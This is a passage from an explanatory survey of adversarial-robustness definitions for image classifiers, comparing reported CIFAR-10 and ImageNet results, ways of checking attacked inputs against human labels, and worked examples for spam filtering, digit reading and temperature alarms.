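where $\varepsilon_i$ is the limit for image $i$. They raise $\varepsilon_i$ a little when the network withstands the attack and lower it when the network fails. Many of the images that ended up with small limits did look ambiguous. But the rule reacts to the network's output, not to the correct label, so it also lowers the limit when a harmless change fools the network. That removes pressure to correct a real error.

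These are the reported effects on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, in each case against the same kind of network without the change:

| Change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Pang and colleagues) | 82.46% → 82.80% | 48.39% → 49.63% | AutoAttack |
| Mixed labels (Dong and colleagues) | 82.67% → 84.26% | 47.35% → 49.05% | AutoAttack |
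| Limits per image (Balaji and colleagues) | 83.20% → 87.26% | 42.36% → 41.16% | PGD, 1,000 steps |

The result for individual limits is harder to judge because the other two rows use a stronger set of attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) notes that MMA, a related method with individual limits, did not beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues found that one network's accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71% on unaltered images but fell from 35.82% to 22.72% under attacks of 16/255.

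Recent methods have made small gains without removing the conflict between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images, which *Generalist++* (2025) describes as persistent. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports that its method, RPAT++, reached 82.63% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 51.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT. *ExGrad* (2026) reports that tripling the robustness weight in TRADES, a 2019 method, raised accuracy under PGD from 50.23% to 53.12% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.94% to 82.40%.

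All these scores compare outputs with the original labels, so training a network to change its output when the correct label changes could lower its robust accuracy. The published figures do not show whether any of the gains came with fewer true misclassifications.

### Changing how researchers score attacks

Researchers can also keep the definition and training unchanged and check the attacked inputs afterwards. Asking people to relabel these inputs identifies false alarms, but it is expensive. Having five people relabel each of the 2,629 images on which the leading CIFAR-10 network failed would require 13,145 judgements. A different network would need new judgements because the attack would produce different images.

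Discarding the inputs that people reject is simple, but it can overstate a network's robustness. An attack usually stops at the first image that changes the output. If people reject that image, the same ball may still contain another that preserves the label and that the network misclassifies. A fairer test would resume the search until people accept an image or the search budget runs out. The share of originals for which people accept an image is then a lower bound on the share with real errors.

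Neither check finds missed errors, because both start from attacks that changed the output. Finding them requires a separate set of inputs that people agree have a new correct label, such as the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues or the edited mathematics problems of Huang and colleagues. Reporting accuracy on such a set beside robust accuracy makes it harder for a model to score well by ignoring the input. However, people have to make the inputs as well as label them, and results on a small set are weak evidence about the rest of the perturbation set.

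### Choosing a definition for three tasks

Spammers alter their messages to get them delivered, while ordinary senders usually have no reason to alter theirs. The incentive-aware loss fits this case, with "deliver" as the favourable label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 messages are spam, and spammers could get 100 of them past the filter. The filter wrongly blocks 6 of the 600 legitimate messages when they are unaltered, but would block 60 if someone altered them. The corrupted-input risk is $(100+60)/1000=16\%$ and the incentive-aware risk is $(100+6)/1000=10.6\%$. The incentive-aware risk is the relevant one unless someone wants to get other people's mail blocked.

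As with malware, the perturbation set should contain only edits that leave the spam able to do its job.

**Digit reading.** If an app reads numbers aloud to a blind user, it should report what the page now shows, so error-region risk is the right target. The developers cannot measure it directly, but they can get close:

1. Find a perturbation limit at which people trying to change a digit's label almost never succeed.
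2. Measure robust accuracy at that limit.
3. At a larger limit, collect altered digits whose new labels people agree on, and score the app against those labels.
4. Let the app decline to read unclear digits, and report how often it does.

If the adversary can change 1% of labels in step 1 and the corrupted-input risk in step 2 is 5%, the error-region risk is between 4% and 6%. The 1% and 5% are both estimates that a better attack could raise, so the range is reliable only if the searches for attacks were thorough. A bank that wants to recover the original amount on a cheque altered by a forger should use the corrupted-input definition instead.

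An alarm should sound when a tank's temperature is 100 degrees or more, but its sensor can be wrong by up to one degree. A reading of 99.6 has no correct label of its own, because the tank could be at 99.2 or 100.5. The correct label depends on the tank's actual temperature, so corrupted-input risk is the right choice here. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise observes that when labels are uncertain, correctness throughout a neighbourhood is harder to achieve than consistency.

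If temperatures are spread evenly from 90 to 110, an alarm set at a reading of 100 can fail for any true temperature between 99 and 101, so its corrupted-input risk is 10%. Treating the reading as the true temperature would give this alarm an error-region risk of zero, even though it can stay silent when the tank is at 100.5. Setting the alarm at 99 leaves the corrupted-input risk at 10%, but every possible failure is then a needless alarm rather than a missed one.

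These figures assume that the sensor always errs in the worst direction. If its error is random and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the alarm set at 100 is wrong only 2.5% of the time. An engineer who expects faults but not sabotage should use this average error rate.
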